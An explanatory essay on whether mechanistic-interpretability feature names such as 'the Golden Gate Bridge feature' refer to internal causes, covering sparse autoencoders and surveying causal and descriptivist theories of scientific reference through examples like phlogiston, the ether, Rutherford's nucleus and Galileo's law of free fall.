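# Whether interpretability features refer to internal causes, and over what range of inputs

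## Features, their names and the question of reference

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers look for parts of the network's internal state that they can understand one at a time, which they call features and give names. The best known is "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", which researchers at the AI company Anthropic described in 2024 in a language model called Claude 3 Sonnet. Such a name looks like it names a component, as "the left ventricle" names a part of the heart. Whether it picks out a part of the network, and whether that part plays a causal role there, is partly an empirical question and partly a question for the philosophy of reference, the relation between a term and the thing it picks out (its referent).

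In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers use basic words such as "concept" and "feature" unclearly and inconsistently, so that papers with similar wording can support quite different conclusions.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers transforms these lists through arithmetic, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Activations are the values of the network's internal units as it processes an input. They change with every input, whereas the network's weights are set during training and stay the same afterwards.

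A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per number, and that space has directions. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, or single units, and an input gives them the activations 3 and 4. This state's position along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Another input might give 4 and −3, which comes to 0 along the same direction even though both neurons are active. A single neuron corresponds to a direction that runs along one axis.

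Some neurons stand for nearly one thing, but many respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a very small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, at an angle to the axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in tiny networks that had to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When all five features were usually present at once, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two opposed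 pairs. At 90% it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Features whose directions are not at right angles interfere, so when one is active its neighbours appear slightly active too, but this does little harm if the neighbours are rarely active. Large networks can store far more features this way, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

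Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition, as a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. Suppose four equally common situations each call for a different next token, and the network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the network predicts that case perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss (the penalty that training drives down) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it is on in two of them, the network always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

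### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

If the meaningful directions do not line up with neurons, researchers need a way to find them. The usual tool since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to express the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet.

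The researchers first run a great deal of text through the language model and record the activations at one chosen place. Each recorded list of numbers, $x$, goes into the SAE's encoder, which computes one number for every entry in the dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and the maximum turns every negative result into zero, so an entry is either off or on to some degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original list from these numbers:

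$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction belonging to entry $i$ and $b$ is a fixed offset. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over the recorded activations:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the gap between the activations and the rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every entry that is on. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of entries at once, and none of them would need to mean anything. The penalty makes the lowest-loss solution a dictionary in which a few entries suffice for any given input.

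No term in this loss depends on whether a person can understand an entry or on how the entry's direction affects the language model's output. Bricken and colleagues saw the second omission as useful because downstream effects can then serve as a separate check. The omission also means that a finished dictionary is initially a description of activations. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is only a proxy for interpretability and that they had no "ground truth" to aim for.

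### Finding and labelling the Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model of March 2024. The SAEs had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million dictionary entries. On a typical token, fewer than 300 entries were active, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the originals. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were "dead" (never active over a sample of ten million tokens), leaving some 12 million in use.

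Nobody can read through 12 million features, so the researchers searched. Their main method was to give the model a short prompt on a topic of interest and list the features most active on a particular word. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top of the list was entry 31164353 of the largest dictionary. The next four were also plausible candidates for a name with "bridge" or "Golden Gate" in it:

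- a feature active on the word "bridge" in several languages
- one for words in phrases that contain "Golden Gate"
- one for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- one for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

A label is the short description that researchers attach to a feature, usually after looking at the inputs that activate it most. Templeton and colleagues ranked passages from large public collections of text by how strongly they activated each feature, and displayed examples from the top twenty. They also had language models write descriptions, and they compared these labels to the variable names in a computer program. Almost all the strongest examples for feature 31164353 were references to the Golden Gate Bridge, so they named it after the bridge.

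They then had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, check the label by scoring about a thousand passages that activated the feature, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label fits the highlighted text cleanly). The label fitted the strongest activations well, but the weaker ones were more mixed and included other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. These scores test whether the bridge is present when the feature is active. Whether the feature is active whenever the bridge comes up was harder to measure, and the researchers offered only a basic check. They found that the feature responded strongly to the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages.

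All of this is evidence about when the feature is active. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, that a good label predicts which texts activate a feature but does not confirm that the feature has any causal role. Templeton and colleagues likewise say of their own examples that a feature could respond to something quite reliably "and then have no function".

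### Ablation, steering and circuits

Researchers test whether a feature has any effect by intervening, which means setting an internal state to a chosen value and letting the rest of the computation run. Ablation removes a feature, for instance by setting it to zero at one position in the text, to see what changes in the output. Steering raises or lowers a feature to push the output in some direction.

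In the Claude 3 Sonnet work, steering went as follows. The researchers split the activations into the part that the SAE could rebuild and the leftover error. They changed the value of one feature in the rebuilt part, added the error back untouched, and passed the result on to the later layers. They did this at every token, and usually tried values between minus ten and ten times the feature's highest activation in the SAE's training data. (What steering did to the model belongs with the evidence on causes.)

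Features work together in circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. A much-studied example is the circuit for completing "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Claims about circuits are inherently causal because they concern what passes from one part to another.

### What the word "feature" means

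Joshi and colleagues list four things that interpretability researchers call a feature: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in an SAE's dictionary, and a node in a circuit. All four are inside the network, but other authors use the word for something outside it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as a property of the input that people can understand and that the activations encode. By this definition, the features of the token "dog" include "animal" and "has four legs". Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions and leaned towards the last, that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

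Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, explain the confusion using a standard distinction in philosophy of mind. The vehicle of a representation is the internal signal that represents something, and its content is what the signal represents. For example, a direction in activation space is a vehicle, and its content might be the Golden Gate Bridge. Whether a feature's name refers to an internal cause is a question about features in the inner sense, meaning directions or units inside a network that researchers treat as one meaningful part of its computation.

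### Two relations

Because the phrase "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" names the bridge, it is easy to confuse the term's relation to a state inside Claude 3 Sonnet with that state's relation to the bridge itself.

The second relation has a lively literature. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, asks how lists of numbers could be about anything, and argues that language models may have a derivative kind of reference, which they inherit from human language through training. Rhee cites features for particular entities as indirect evidence. But that evidence depends on the first relation, because it counts only if the name "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" picks out something in the model. What follows is about whether it does.

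Either relation can hold without the other. If the sceptics are right and no state of a language model is about anything in the world, the researcher's term could still pick out a definite state, just as "third gear" picks out part of a gearbox that is not about anything. Or suppose that Claude 3 Sonnet does represent the bridge, but through several directions acting together. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together specify New York City, even with no feature for the city itself. A singular name might then pick out nothing in the network.

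The first relation is uncertain because the feature's serial number, 31164353, belongs to an entry in the SAE, which is a different network from Claude 3 Sonnet. The entry exists, but Claude 3 Sonnet may not have a part that corresponds to it. Bricken and colleagues asked in 2023 whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They did not take a side, although they thought it telling that similar features appeared in different models.

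### Input distributions and the two questions

An input distribution describes which kinds of input a system receives and how often. For example, a postal worker in Norway might sort letters for twenty years by the rule that the four digits before the town's name are the postcode. The rule would almost never be wrong for the letters she receives. It would fail in Germany, where postcodes have five digits, but it would work in Denmark, even though she has never handled a Danish letter.

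Her rule has a tested range, the letters on which she has checked it, and an accurate range, the letters for which it is correct. Claims about features also have both ranges, which cover interventions as well as inputs. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text alone, with no images and none of the formatted conversations Anthropic had used to fine-tune the model. The examples used to label the features came from similar text. Yet the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to photographs of the bridge. So a feature's label can be accurate beyond the data used to produce it, but the method does not show how far.

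Does a name such as "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" refer to an internal cause, meaning a state of the network that affects its later computation? If so, does the name refer to that cause only within the range of inputs and interventions researchers have tested, or also beyond it?

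## How causal theories fix the reference of scientific terms

Scientists often name something before they can observe it or know much about it. "Electron" and "neutrino" came into use this way, and so did "phlogiston", the name eighteenth-century chemists gave to a substance they thought escaped from things as they burned. A theory of reference for scientific terms should explain why "electron" refers to something real and "phlogiston" doesn't. It should also explain how physicists around 1900 could talk about electrons when much of what they believed about them was wrong.

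### Reference by description

According to descriptivism, speakers associate a term with a description, and the term refers to whatever fits it. If nothing fits, the term is empty. In a more flexible version, the description is a cluster of properties, some more important than others, and the referent needs only enough of the important ones. Both versions easily explain why "phlogiston" refers to nothing. Chemists described it as a substance that combustible materials contain and give off in burning, and no substance does this.

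Descriptivism has more trouble with terms that survive a change of theory. Hoefer and Martí, in *Realism, Reference & Perspective*, consider what the physicist J. J. Thomson would have said about electrons in 1906. Like a physicist today, he would have said that they make up cathode rays, have a constant mass and negative charge, and help to compose atoms. He would also have said that an electron has a definite position at every moment, follows a continuous path and is nothing like a wave, all of which physicists now deny. If a term refers only to things that fit the whole description, Thomson's word "electron" referred to nothing. The philosopher Hilary Putnam spelled out the worry that if no theoretical term of fifty years ago referred, today's terms probably don't either.

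A descriptivist can reply that only the core of Thomson's description fixes the reference, and that he got the core right. Hoefer and Martí object that this identifies the core in hindsight. For descriptivism to be a theory of what Thomson's word meant, Thomson and his colleagues must themselves have given the core properties the most weight. Scientists do not reliably choose the properties that later research upholds. Physicists long treated having no mass as central to what a neutrino is, but in 1998 they found that neutrinos have mass.

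### Reference by naming

In 1970 the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that people regularly refer to things they cannot correctly describe. Many speakers know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist at Caltech. That description also fits Murray Gell-Mann, yet when these speakers say "Feynman" they are talking about Feynman. Kripke proposed that someone first names a thing, after perceiving it or picking it out by a description, and that later speakers borrow the name from earlier ones. This chain of borrowing connects the name to the thing, whatever the speakers believe about it.

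Kripke and Putnam extended this causal theory to kinds of substance. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) uses gold as its example. People name gold from samples, and the name then covers everything with the same internal structure, which for gold means atomic number 79, even if the people who named it didn't know what an atomic number is.

Since nobody can point at a sample of an unobservable thing, people name it by pointing at its effects. Psillos (1999), in *Scientific Realism*, gives the example of electricity. Benjamin Franklin introduced the word for whatever causes sparks and lightning, and added that it was possibly a substance that could flow. André Ampère introduced the French word for whatever causes currents and electromagnets, and he had a different view of what that cause was like. According to the causal theory, if one thing does cause all these effects,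 both men referred to it and disagreed about its nature. Later physicists could then improve on both accounts while still referring to the same thing, a continuity that descriptivism has trouble explaining.

In the causal theory, a description can still help attach a name to its referent. One of Kripke's examples is "Jack the Ripper", a name for whoever committed a series of murders in London in 1888. But later speakers do not need to know that description, and the name does not mean "the person who committed those murders".

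### Phlogiston and the gold nugget

The usual objection to the causal theory of unobservables is that it makes reference too easy. If chemists introduced "phlogiston" for whatever is causally involved in combustion, then the word referred to oxygen all along. Every phenomenon presumably has some cause, so any term introduced to explain one would refer to something. Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, concludes that the theory makes it trivial to say that the terms of a mature science refer. Michael Devitt, who worked out the causal theory in detail, suggested to Cummiskey that a term is empty when no "appropriate" aspect of reality prompted its use. Cummiskey replies that this is uninformative until someone explains what makes an aspect appropriate. The philosopher Larry Laudan pointed out the related oddity that, if sharing a causal role is enough, Aristotle's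 natural place, Newton's gravitational force and Einstein's curved space-time all name the cause of free fall.

One defence of the causal theory, which Hao gives in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, is that Putnam never held such a crude view. Putnam thought we should treat a false description as a mistake about a real thing if the speaker would have accepted a reasonable correction. Niels Bohr later corrected his description of the electron, but turning the description of phlogiston into one of oxygen would not be a reasonable correction. Hao accepts these verdicts but notes that Putnam gave no test for what is reasonable.

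Hoefer and Martí defend the causal theory by treating naming as a process. After someone introduces a term, scientists look for ways to produce, detect and measure the thing, and the term acquires a settled use once they agree on these "epistemic handles". The apparent handles on phlogiston failed as chemists did more experiments, so the term never acquired a referent. This is the right verdict, but it depends on what chemists went on to do. Hoefer and Martí allow that if chemists had kept the word and revised their beliefs far enough, "phlogiston" might have come to name oxygen. They also accept that speakers cannot always tell whether their own terms refer, and compare reference to knowledge, which also depends on facts outside the mind.

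The causal theory also faces the qua problem ("qua" is Latin for "as"). Suppose someone points at a nugget and says, "Let's call this stuff gold." The nugget is a sample of gold, but it is also a sample of metal and of matter. Adding "and everything with the same internal structure" does not settle which kind the speaker has named, because the members of each kind share some internal structure. Only gold has atoms with 79 protons, but copper and iron also have loosely held electrons, and nearly everything around us is made of atoms. The speaker is in causal contact with all three kinds, so causal contact cannot determine which one the name refers to. A similar problem arises when someone names an unobservable cause by its observed effect, because a whole chain of causes leads up to that effect.

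Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who defended the causal theory, concluded that the person who introduces a term must also have in mind a description that determines which kind is meant. P. Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher reached a similar conclusion in 2000. According to Hao, their solution allows descriptions that mention only contingent properties of the kind, so a person can name gold without knowing what makes something gold.

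### Mixing causes and descriptions

Theories that combine the two approaches are called causal descriptivist. They require a real causal connection or a description of one, and they differ over what the description should contain. Frederick Kroon, following David Lewis, put the causal element into the description, so that a term refers to whatever fits "the thing that causes such-and-such". Psillos also requires that the information speakers associate with the term actually originate in the properties of the thing.

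Berent Enç argued in 1976 that the description should include an explanatory mechanism, meaning the properties by which the thing is supposed to produce its effects. Hao adapts an example of his. A gardener finds his lettuces destroyed and decides to call the culprit Snowwhite. The next morning his teacup is broken. If he has inferred nothing about the culprit from tooth marks or footprints, he has no basis for saying whether Snowwhite broke it, and Hao doubts that the gardener has named anything.

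Cummiskey argues that a broad category such as "substance" cannot replace the mechanism. Phlogiston was meant to be a substance, and oxygen is one, so "the substance involved in burning" fits oxygen. Chemists rejected the mechanism, in which something leaves the burning object. Cummiskey thinks that scientists often express such mechanisms through a metaphor whose details they can fill in later. For example, physicists thought of the ether, the supposed carrier of light, as something like a liquid, without knowing in what ways it would resemble one.

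Robert Nola's 1980 version is more specific about circumstances. Nola holds that scientists who introduce a term $T$ believe something of the form "all $T$ have a causal power $P$, which in circumstances $C$ causes observations $O$". The thing may exercise $P$ only in a particular experimental arrangement, which makes it easier for the description to be true. However, if $P$ fixes the reference of $T$, it seems that "$T$ has $P$" is true by definition and that nobody could discover that it is false.

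### Psillos's three conditions

Psillos developed the best-known hybrid. Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, restates it as three conditions. A term $t$ in a theory $T$ refers to an entity $x$ when all of them hold:

- **Causal link:** scientists introduce or use $t$ to pick out some causal origin $x$ of a set of observed phenomena $\phi$.
- **Satisfaction:** $x$ fits the core causal-explanatory description of $\phi$ that goes with $t$ in $T$.
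- **Tracking:** this core description captures the kind-constitutive properties of $x$ that are indispensable to the causal explanation of $\phi$ in $T$.

The core description states what anything must be like to play the causal role of $x$. Kind-constitutive properties make a thing a member of its kind, as having the molecular structure H₂O makes something water. A property is indispensable if no other property in the theory, except one made up for the purpose, could explain the same things.

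Together, the conditions narrow down what a term could refer to. Everything that helps cause the phenomena meets the causal condition. Satisfaction rules out candidates that do not fit the core description, and tracking is meant to leave only one. Oxygen meets the causal condition for "phlogiston", but the core description requires phlogiston to be released in combustion. Neither oxygen nor anything else with the required properties is released, so no candidate remains. When a term does refer, scientists can add to its description, or drop parts outside the core, and still be talking about the same thing.

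### The ether and gravity

Psillos's own test case was the luminiferous ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought filled space and carried light waves. Physicists have abandoned the ether and now speak of the electromagnetic field, but Psillos argues that "ether" referred to that field. Both are supposed to be a dynamical structure that stores light's energy and through which light travels at a finite speed. Psillos treats these shared properties as the core. He places the physicists' belief that the ether was a mechanical, material thing outside the core, as a mistake about the ether's nature.

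Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, replies that the physicists themselves considered different descriptions essential. James Clerk Maxwell argued at the end of his treatise on electromagnetism that energy travelling from one body to another must reside in some material substance on the way. For Maxwell, then, nothing immaterial could have played the ether's role. Stanford suspects that Psillos chose the core descriptions partly by looking at present-day physics. Even if Psillos chose correctly, Maxwell did not, and Stanford sees no reason to think that scientists today are better at judging which of their descriptions are essential. The biologist August Weismann made a similar mistake in the 1890s when he insisted that different cells must receive different parts of the hereditary material to develop differently.

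This argument weakens Psillos's conditions as a test that scientists could apply to their own terms while a theory is still current. That matters to realists, who want grounds for trusting present theories. The conditions may still be correct as an account of what reference consists in, because a term could meet them even if its users misjudged which properties were essential.

Rivat objects that Psillos's conditions make reference too easy in the case of the ether. He agrees with the philosopher Steven French that being mechanical and being made of molecules were among the properties that made the ether what it was. Without them, only a small cluster of properties remains, which very different things could share. "Ether" might then refer to the electromagnetic field, or equally to a background space-time containing collections of photons.

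He seems to make reference too hard to achieve in the case of gravity. Newton's gravitational force and the curved space-time of Einstein's general relativity play the same causal role when an apple falls, but their core descriptions conflict. Newton's force acts at a distance, whereas gravitational effects spread locally in Einstein's theory. Curved space-time therefore does not fit Newton's description, and Newton's term appears to refer to nothing. Yet Rivat thinks we are justified in identifying the cause of falling with a relation between distant massive bodies near the Earth, where space-time is only slightly curved.

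Changing the amount of detail in the core description cannot by itself solve both problems. A thinner description would help Newton's term to refer, but it would let even more things count as the ether. A richer one would exclude those rivals but make it harder for Newton's term to refer. Rivat thinks the problems arise because Psillos's conditions do not determine the scale at which to look for a cause. For example, Galileo's word "heaviness" could refer to a property of falling bodies, to a force between them and the Earth, to the curvature of space-time or to a collection of gravitons (hypothetical particles of gravity). Rivat proposes tying reference to the range over which a theory is accurate.

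In a later chapter, *Causal descriptivism and the reference of theoretical terms* (2012), Psillos no longer required the description to give kind-constitutive properties, only stable ones that identify the thing. He acknowledged that it is hard to say how much description is enough, and relied on scientists usually taking care to include neither too little nor too much. Hao doubts that care suffices, since careful physicists attributed several properties to electrons that, according to quantum theory, they do not have. Hoefer and Martí object that the new version still cannot handle the neutrino. Physicists proposed it to account for energy and angular momentum that seemed to go missing in a type of radioactive decay, and it would be odd to say that neutrinos cause the conservation of energy. Hao finds this example debatable, because physicists had already studied that decay in many experiments.

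### Adding the experimental conditions

Hao keeps the idea that a term needs both a causal link and a true description, but changes what the description contains. It now lists the causal properties by which the thing produces the observed phenomena, and specifies the experimental arrangement in which the thing appears to have those properties, including how to build the apparatus and the surroundings in which to use it. Scientists do not have to put all this into words. They can point at the apparatus, as long as they know how it works.

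The second part is meant to let a description remain exactly true when the theory behind it falls. Early particle physicists believed that electrons have a definite position and momentum. According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle they do not, because the uncertainties in the two must satisfy

$$\Delta x \, \Delta p \geq \hbar/2$$

where $\hbar$ is a very small constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Early physicists detected electrons in cloud chambers, which show a particle's path as a trail of droplets. Suppose that a trail locates an electron to within a tenth of a millimetre. The principle then requires an uncertainty in momentum of at least 5 × 10⁻³¹ kg m/s. For a fast electron with an energy of a million electronvolts, that is less than a billionth of its momentum, far too little for a cloud chamber to reveal. "In this apparatus, electrons appear to have a definite position and momentum"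 was true then and is true now. The instructions for building the chamber still work as well.

Hao's most striking case is that of the chemist Joseph Priestley, who in 1774 focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas in which candles burned unusually strongly. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it contained no phlogiston and could therefore absorb more of it. Hao uses the case against Rivat because Priestley's theory was wrong at every scale. But Priestley's instructions still produce oxygen, and the properties he observed were enough to identify it, so Hao concludes that he was referring to oxygen when he talked about the gas in his jar. Kitcher had already argued that the same phrase referred on some occasions and not on others, depending on what Priestley intended. Stanford objects to Kitcher that this saves reference only where the speaker's theory plays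 no part in it, which does little to help defend the theories. The objection seems to apply to Hao's treatment of Priestley too.

Hao's account deals well with phlogiston, because burning objects release nothing in the way the theory requires, however carefully one specifies the conditions. The account also offers an answer to the qua problem, since the listed properties must belong to all and only the members of one kind in that experimental setting. This requirement is hard to meet. Hoefer and Martí note that the cathode-ray tubes of Thomson's day also contained negatively charged ions, so "the negative particles in the tube" would not have singled out electrons. Thomson's measurements distinguished electrons from ions, because his particles had a mass-to-charge ratio roughly 1,400 times smaller than that of a hydrogen atom, which no ion could match.

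The same approach could help with Newtonian gravity, because Newton's description might hold under the conditions in which astronomers and engineers tested it. It helps less with the ether, because someone still has to decide whether being mechanical belongs on the list of causal properties, and instructions for an optical experiment do not settle that. Much also depends on the word "appear", since burning wood did appear to an eighteenth-century chemist to give something off. Hao replies that electrons do have the properties in question at a coarser level of description, which physicists can derive from quantum theory by ignoring negligible effects. No such derivation exists for phlogiston. But scientists needed the later theory to show this, so Stanford's doubt about whether they can judge their own terms remains. Hao also leaves open how realists should explain successful theories whose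 central terms referred to nothing.

Hao also claims that a term introduced under narrow conditions refers to the same thing everywhere, including where nobody has yet tested what scientists believe about it. Even if the first cloud chambers were all in the northern hemisphere, and a cautious physicist included that in the description, "electron" would not mean "electron in the northern hemisphere". For Hao, the experimental conditions help to attach the term to a thing, much as looking at a cat helps someone to name it, and after that the term's meaning is just the thing itself. This avoids Nola's unwelcome result that electrons have, by definition, the properties by which physicists first identified them. It also explains how physicists could discover that beta particles, which they had named in experiments on radioactivity, are electrons.

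## Restricting reference to the range where a theory is accurate

For Hao, experimental conditions help attach a term to a thing but do not remain part of the term's meaning. Rivat argues that the range in which a theory works has a more lasting role, because it limits the kind of thing the theory's terms can refer to. His argument starts with the cause of falling.

### The problem of scale

In his later works, Galileo used "heaviness" for whatever makes bodies near the ground fall. Rivat follows a reading in which Galileo thought of it as a quality inside each body and took no position on its deeper nature. But whether we identify the cause as a property of the body, a force, curved space-time or gravitons depends on how much of the world we consider and in how much detail. This is another case of the qua problem, in which the candidate referents are found at different scales.

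Rivat objects to letting Galileo's intentions decide what his term refers to. Galileo would have needed information from his theory to single out one candidate in his mind, and reference would then depend on how much each scientist liked to speculate. Another option is to say that the term refers to whatever the theory is about when read literally, but people disagree about how far a theory extends. A strict empiricist would say that Galileo's theory covers falling stones but not any unobservable cause of their fall.

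Rivat wants a limit that depends much less on anyone's opinions, so he bases it on the conditions under which the theory's predictions are correct.

### The constraint and the three conditions

Roughly, a term can refer only to things we can pick out under the conditions where its theory predicts correctly. More precisely, under what Rivat calls the semantic constraint, a term $t$ in a theory $T$ refers to an entity $x$ only if $x$ is specifiable within the domain marked out by the range of parameters where $T$ is empirically accurate.

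A parameter is a quantity on which a theory's predictions depend, such as distance, energy or temperature. An entity is specifiable within a domain if it has all the properties required to belong there. For instance, the domain of things larger than 10⁻¹¹ metres includes atoms but not their nuclei. If a theory describes a material as a lattice of small blocks, and its predictions go wrong once the blocks are smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre, then its terms do not refer to blocks smaller than that. Similarly, if a theory's predictions fail at very low temperatures, its terms do not refer to compounds that exist only in extreme cold. "Scale" here can therefore mean temperature as well as size. Rivat expects that sciences with less mathematics will need a looser notion of parameter, which covers differences in kind as well as in quantity, and any extension to neural networks would need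 the same.

Building the constraint into Psillos's account gives three conditions, which Rivat calls CST*. Let $R$ be the range of parameters over which $T$ is empirically accurate. The term $t$ refers to $x$ when:

- **C\* (causal link):** scientists introduce or use $t$ to pick out a causal origin $x$ of some observed phenomena $\phi$, and $x$ lies within the domain that $R$ marks out.
- **S\* (satisfaction):** $x$ fits the core causal-explanatory description of $\phi$ that goes with $t$ in $T$.
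- **T\* (tracking):** this core description is indexed to $R$, so that only what it attributes to $x$ within that range helps to fix the reference.

The satisfaction condition is the same as Psillos's. The range now limits the candidates in the first condition. In the third, it replaces his requirement that the description capture what makes the thing a member of its kind.

None of the conditions involves evidence. Rivat writes that what scientists know at a given time affects "our assessment of referential success and not the semantic constraint itself". The constraint concerns the range where the theory is accurate, whether or not anyone has checked. To judge whether a term refers, however, scientists have to rely on the range they have tested, or on an estimate of how much further the theory will hold. Rivat recommends assuming that a theory's terms refer to nothing in unexplored domains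 until there is evidence to the contrary. This advice concerns what to believe, and a scientist who follows it may well deny that a term refers when it does.

### Rutherford's nucleus

In the early 1910s, Ernest Rutherford, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired positively charged alpha particles at thin metal foils. A few bounced back. Rutherford explained this by supposing that each atom has a small, heavy, charged nucleus at its centre.

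The experiments put limits on both the mass and the size of this nucleus. In a head-on collision, a particle rebounds only from something heavier than itself. An alpha particle has about 7,300 times the mass of an electron, so single electrons could not have turned it back. As for size, an alpha particle heading straight for a nucleus slows down until electrical repulsion has used up its kinetic energy $E$. For a nucleus with $Z$ units of charge, this happens at a distance

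$$d = \frac{2Ze^2}{4\pi\varepsilon_0 E}$$

where $e$ is the unit of charge and $\varepsilon_0$ is the electric constant. For gold, $Z$ is 79. An alpha particle of 7.7 million electronvolts then gets to within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres. If such particles scatter as they would from a concentrated charge, that charge must fit inside this distance, which is about 5,000 times smaller than the radius of a gold atom.

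Because the particles came no closer than $d$, any spherical arrangement of the same charge inside that distance would have deflected them in the same way. Rutherford therefore could not tell whether the nucleus was a point, a uniform ball or a cluster of smaller things, or whether the classical laws he had used would fail at shorter distances. Physicists needed particles with more energy to find out.

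On Rivat's conditions, the range of the experiments restricts the candidates to compact, dense things inside atoms, with no finer detail than the alpha particles could reveal. Rutherford's core description, of a tiny and massive positive charge that repels alpha particles, then selects the nucleus from among them. Any picture of the nucleus as a point goes beyond that range and doesn't help fix the reference, so the term can refer even though the picture is false. "Atomic nucleus" therefore referred successfully, but not to individual neutrons. Whether it referred to protons is less clear, because Rutherford later found evidence that nuclei contain them by knocking hydrogen nuclei out of nitrogen.

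A collection of protons and neutrons also fits Rutherford's description, and Rivat relies on the restriction in C\* to exclude such finer-grained candidates. He acknowledges that he must therefore assume that the world contains nuclei as well as the particles that make them up. Someone who thinks a nucleus simply is its protons and neutrons will see only one candidate, and so no problem of scale for the restriction to solve.

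### Free fall with correction terms

Physicists found the limits of Rutherford's theory through further experiments. Sometimes they can estimate a theory's limits beforehand, as they can for the law of free fall.

According to Galileo's law, a body near the ground falls with a constant acceleration $g$, whatever its height $z$. According to Newton's, the acceleration depends on the distance to the centre of the Earth. If $R_E$ is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, the acceleration at height $z$ is

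$$g(z) = g\left(\frac{R_E}{R_E + z}\right)^2$$

At 10 km, roughly where airliners fly, gravity is 0.3% weaker than on the ground. At 400 km, it is 11.5% weaker. Galileo's law therefore becomes inaccurate gradually, and where its accurate range ends depends on how much error we allow. If we allow 1%, the range ends near 32 km, and if we allow 0.1%, it ends near 3.2 km. Rivat accepts that someone has to choose a reasonable standard of accuracy. Once they have, the limit no longer depends on anyone's beliefs about what heaviness is.

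This calculation uses Newton's law to find the limits of Galileo's. A physicist who had never heard of Newton could still have estimated them by turning Galileo's law into an effective theory, meaning one whose own mathematics indicates where it will stop working. She starts by suspecting that the law fails at great heights, and introduces an unknown height $z_0$ to stand for the limit. She then adds every correction that depends on $z/z_0$ and is consistent with the principles she wants to keep, each with an unknown coefficient:

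$$\frac{d^2z}{dt^2} = -g\left(1 + a_1\frac{z}{z_0} + a_2\left(\frac{z}{z_0}\right)^2 + \cdots\right)$$

Suppose she has measured gravity up to 10 km and found it 0.31% weaker there. If she assumes, as physicists usually do at first, that coefficients like $a_1$ are about 1 in size, then $z/z_0$ is about 0.0031 at 10 km, so $z_0$ is about 3,200 km. The true $z_0$ is the Earth's radius, and $a_1$ is −2, so her estimate is too low by a factor of two but has the right order of magnitude. She can also correctly predict, without measuring above 10 km, that the error will grow in proportion to height and reach 1% near 32 km.

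The corrections also behave differently near the limit. Expanding Newton's formula with $z_0$ equal to the Earth's radius gives the coefficients −2, 3, −4 and so on. At 400 km, the first correction alone makes gravity 12.6% weaker, and adding the second changes this to 11.4%, close to the true value. At 6,371 km, the terms in the brackets are 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on, and their sum does not converge, so the physicist cannot make the law work there by adding more corrections.

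In an earlier paper, *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, Rivat (2020) defines an effective theory by this pattern. As physicists add corrections, the theory's predictions stay nearly the same on one side of the limiting scale and grow larger and larger on the other. Galileo's original law contains no such scale, so he could not have found the law's limits from the law itself. The method still needs measurements, and its assumption about the size of the coefficients can be wrong.

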